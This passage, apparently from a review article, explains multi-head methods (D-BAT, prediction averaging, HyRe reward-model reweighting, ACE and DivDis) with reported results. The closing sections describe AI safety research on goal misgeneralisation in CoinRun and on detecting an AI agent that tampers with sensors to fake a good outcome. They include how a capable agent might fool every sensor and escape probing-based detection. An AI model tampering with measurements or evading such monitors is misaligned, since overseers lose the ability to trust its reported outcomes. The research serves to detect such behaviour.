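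In a smaller test, Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They then blended an image of a zero with an image of a one in varying proportions, including some that extrapolated beyond either digit. All the pairs classified real digits with about 99% accuracy, but ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between zero and one, while the D-BAT pairs were also uncertain far from it.

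### Averaging to cancel errors

Averaging can also produce the right answer when every head is wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* with the example of classifying dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and indoors, cows are spotted and on grass, and camels are brown and on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both are then given a photograph of a brown dog on grass.

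| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two models make different mistakes, but their average is correct because the shape contributes to the same class in both, while the misleading features contribute to different classes.

The effect grows with the number of misleading features. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, two models each use two reliable features and three unreliable ones, with no features in common. Suppose each unreliable feature has a 0.3 probability of pointing to a particular wrong class. All three of a model's unreliable features must point to that class to outweigh its reliable ones, which happens 2.7% of the time. To mislead the average of the two models, at least five of the six unreliable features must point to it,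 which happens 1.1% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicts the digit perfectly during training. They trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights. When 70% of the patch colours no longer followed the digit, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their average scored 78.6%. At 90%, the scores were 26.0%, 26.6% and 29.3%. Averaging helped little when there was only one misleading feature, because both networks had learned it.

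Averaging is therefore less promising for the problem that DivDis and D-BAT were built for. Waterbirds has two classes and one main shortcut, the background. With only one wrong class, the heads' errors cannot be spread across different wrong classes. When the bird head and the background head disagree, the average follows the more confident one, which may be the background head. Lin and colleagues also found that averaging can hurt if one model is much weaker or much more confident than the other.

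The D-BAT results fit this explanation. The table compares the average of two networks with the better one, chosen with validation labels.

| Dataset | Better network | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from the test hospital | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from another hospital | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| Office-Home, unlabelled test images | 51.1% | 52.7% |
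| Office-Home, unlabelled images in another style | 51.7% | 54.5% |

Choosing one head worked better on the datasets with two classes, and averaging worked better on Office-Home, which has 65. Most of the Office-Home gain comes from averaging itself, since averaging two ordinary networks gave 52.0% and 53.9% in the same two tests, less than a percentage point below D-BAT.

### Reweighting heads with a few labels

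A compromise between keeping one head and averaging them all is to give more weight to the heads that do better on a few labelled examples. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) presents such a method, called HyRe, developed mainly for reward models. Developers train a reward model to score an AI assistant's answers, using pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. People disagree about what makes an answer good, so the same preference data can support several valid scoring rules.

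HyRe starts with equal weights for all K heads. If head k makes Lₖ mistakes on the labelled examples, its new weight is

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

and the final prediction is the weighted average. For example, suppose that three heads make zero, one and three mistakes on five pairs. The exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Each additional mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. No head needs further training, and the update takes one pass through the network.

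Counting mistakes worked better than using cross-entropy loss. On one set of prompts that an assistant should refuse, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with mistake counts but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single mislabelled pair can nearly eliminate a good head.

The main experiments used 100 heads on one backbone, which added only 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters. Each head's output included the output of a fixed network with random weights, which kept the heads from becoming identical. No loss trained them to disagree. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, with the labels counted separately for each part of the collection.

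| Version | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, found with the test labels | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains over the original models are modest. In the smaller model, a single label made the prediction worse and five labels only restored the original accuracy. The last row shows that some combinations of the heads are considerably better than those found with ten labels.

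When preferences conflict, fine-tuning adapts a model much further to one goal than reweighting the heads does, but it loses much more accuracy on the other. Lee, Williams and colleagues used one dataset of preferences for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. Fine-tuning on harmlessness reached 73.3% accuracy on harmlessness but only 32.1% on helpfulness. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% to 64.2%.

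Targeted labels helped less here than they did with DivDis. On RewardBench, five random labels per test gave 87.0%, and two targeted strategies gave 86.7% and 87.1%. With 40 labels, the random strategy reached 88.8% and the better targeted one 89.8%. One possible reason is that people may also disagree on examples where the heads disagree, which would make those labels less useful for identifying the best head.

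HyRe can only combine the heads it has. If they have all learned the same rule, reweighting them has no effect, and if no combination of them matches the intended rule, reweighting cannot recover it. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, HyRe scored 75.2% and equal weights scored 71.5%, but the standard deviations of 5.3 and 3.4 points make that difference uncertain. HyRe did not improve results on four other datasets from the same benchmark, which cover online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. On Camelyon17, reweighting did better than fine-tuning when both used four or eight labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew.

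Whoever supplies the labelled examples also has some control over the model. Lee, Williams and colleagues warn that a malicious user could steer it towards harmful preferences, and suggest filtering the examples and recording the weights.

### The coin or the right-hand wall

Two applications come from AI safety research. The first uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right in the training levels, so "reach the coin" and "go right" explain every reward equally well. This is a complete spurious correlation between the two goals. When the coin is elsewhere, a standard agent tends to run past it to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal.

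In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported that an agent using an early form of ACE solved this problem without any new rewards in the changed levels. According to Fortune (2023), the agent compared the new levels with the old ones and formed two hypotheses about its goal. It needed 50 examples with the coin in different places to learn the right one. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, told Fortune that it had made good progress with half as many.

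The developers' baseline was an agent that moved and jumped to the right at random. A normally trained agent reached the coin only slightly more often. A "prudent" agent that pursued both goals beat the baseline by twice the trained agent's margin, and an agent that received one answer from a person beat it by more than four times the trained agent's margin. To give that answer, the person looks at two images, one that scores highly under each goal, and chooses which deserves the reward.

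The prudent agent keeps both heads, which works here because an agent can often collect the coin and still go right. It would not work if the goals required opposite actions. The person's answer matters because the changed levels contain no rewards, so an agent can learn from them that two goals are possible but not which one the designers meant. An agent that picks the coin without asking must have a built-in preference for that kind of goal, which might be wrong in another game. CoinRun is also an unusually easy case, with only two obvious goals that a person can tell apart in a picture.

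### Tampered measurements

The second application is detecting measurement tampering. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is still in a vault, and an AI agent can either protect the diamond or make the sensors report that it is safe. A model trained on the sensor readings could learn to predict what the sensors will report rather than whether the diamond is there. If no sensors were tampered with in the training data, both rules fit it perfectly.

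Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two datasets for this problem, *Diamond in a Vault* and *Generated Stories*. In the source data, the measurements are known to be accurate. The target data are harder cases in which an agent may have tampered with the measurements, and about 10% of these are "fake positives", where every measurement looks good but the outcome was bad. One head should learn to predict the measurements and the other to predict what actually happened.

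Developers can tell these heads apart without target labels by using their knowledge of how tampering works. In these datasets, the agent never tampers when the real outcome is good, so the two rules can conflict only when the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. ACE therefore trains the heads on that one kind of disagreement and always assigns the "bad" answer to the same head, which becomes the tampering detector. Avoiding target labels is useful because a person who sees only the measurements may be unable to label a fake positive.

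The researchers scored each method by its AUROC (another name for the AUC) for ranking real positives above fake ones, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They used three other methods for comparison:

- A classifier trained only on the trusted cases.
- A model that predicts whether all the measurements will be good.
- "Probing for evidence of tamper", which trains a classifier to recognise untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other.

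Probing had the highest AUROC on both datasets, at 0.985 on *Diamond in a Vault* and 0.961 on *Generated Stories*. ACE came within 1% of probing on *Diamond in a Vault*. On *Generated Stories*, ACE trailed probing but was well ahead of the two weakest methods. DivDis also beat those two on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on *Generated Stories*.

ACE compares more favourably with probing than it appears from the ranking, because probing uses extra information. Probing learns from failed tampering, where an agent has fooled some sensors but not others. ACE and DivDis ignored these disagreements between sensors and treated all untrusted cases as unlabelled. A sufficiently capable agent might fool every sensor each time, leaving probing with no failed attempts to learn from. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful in that situation, but they did not test it on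 data without failed attempts.

These results call for caution. The lower bound for ACE was 0.1, almost exactly the true share of fake positives, which a developer working with a real agent would not know. The language models were small, with 350 million and one billion parameters. Probing scored higher here than in earlier published results, which were 0.95 and 0.86. The researchers attribute this to subtle differences in training and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Finally, all the untrusted cases are harder than the trusted ones, so the heads could learn to disagree because a case is difficult rather than because an agent tampered with it.
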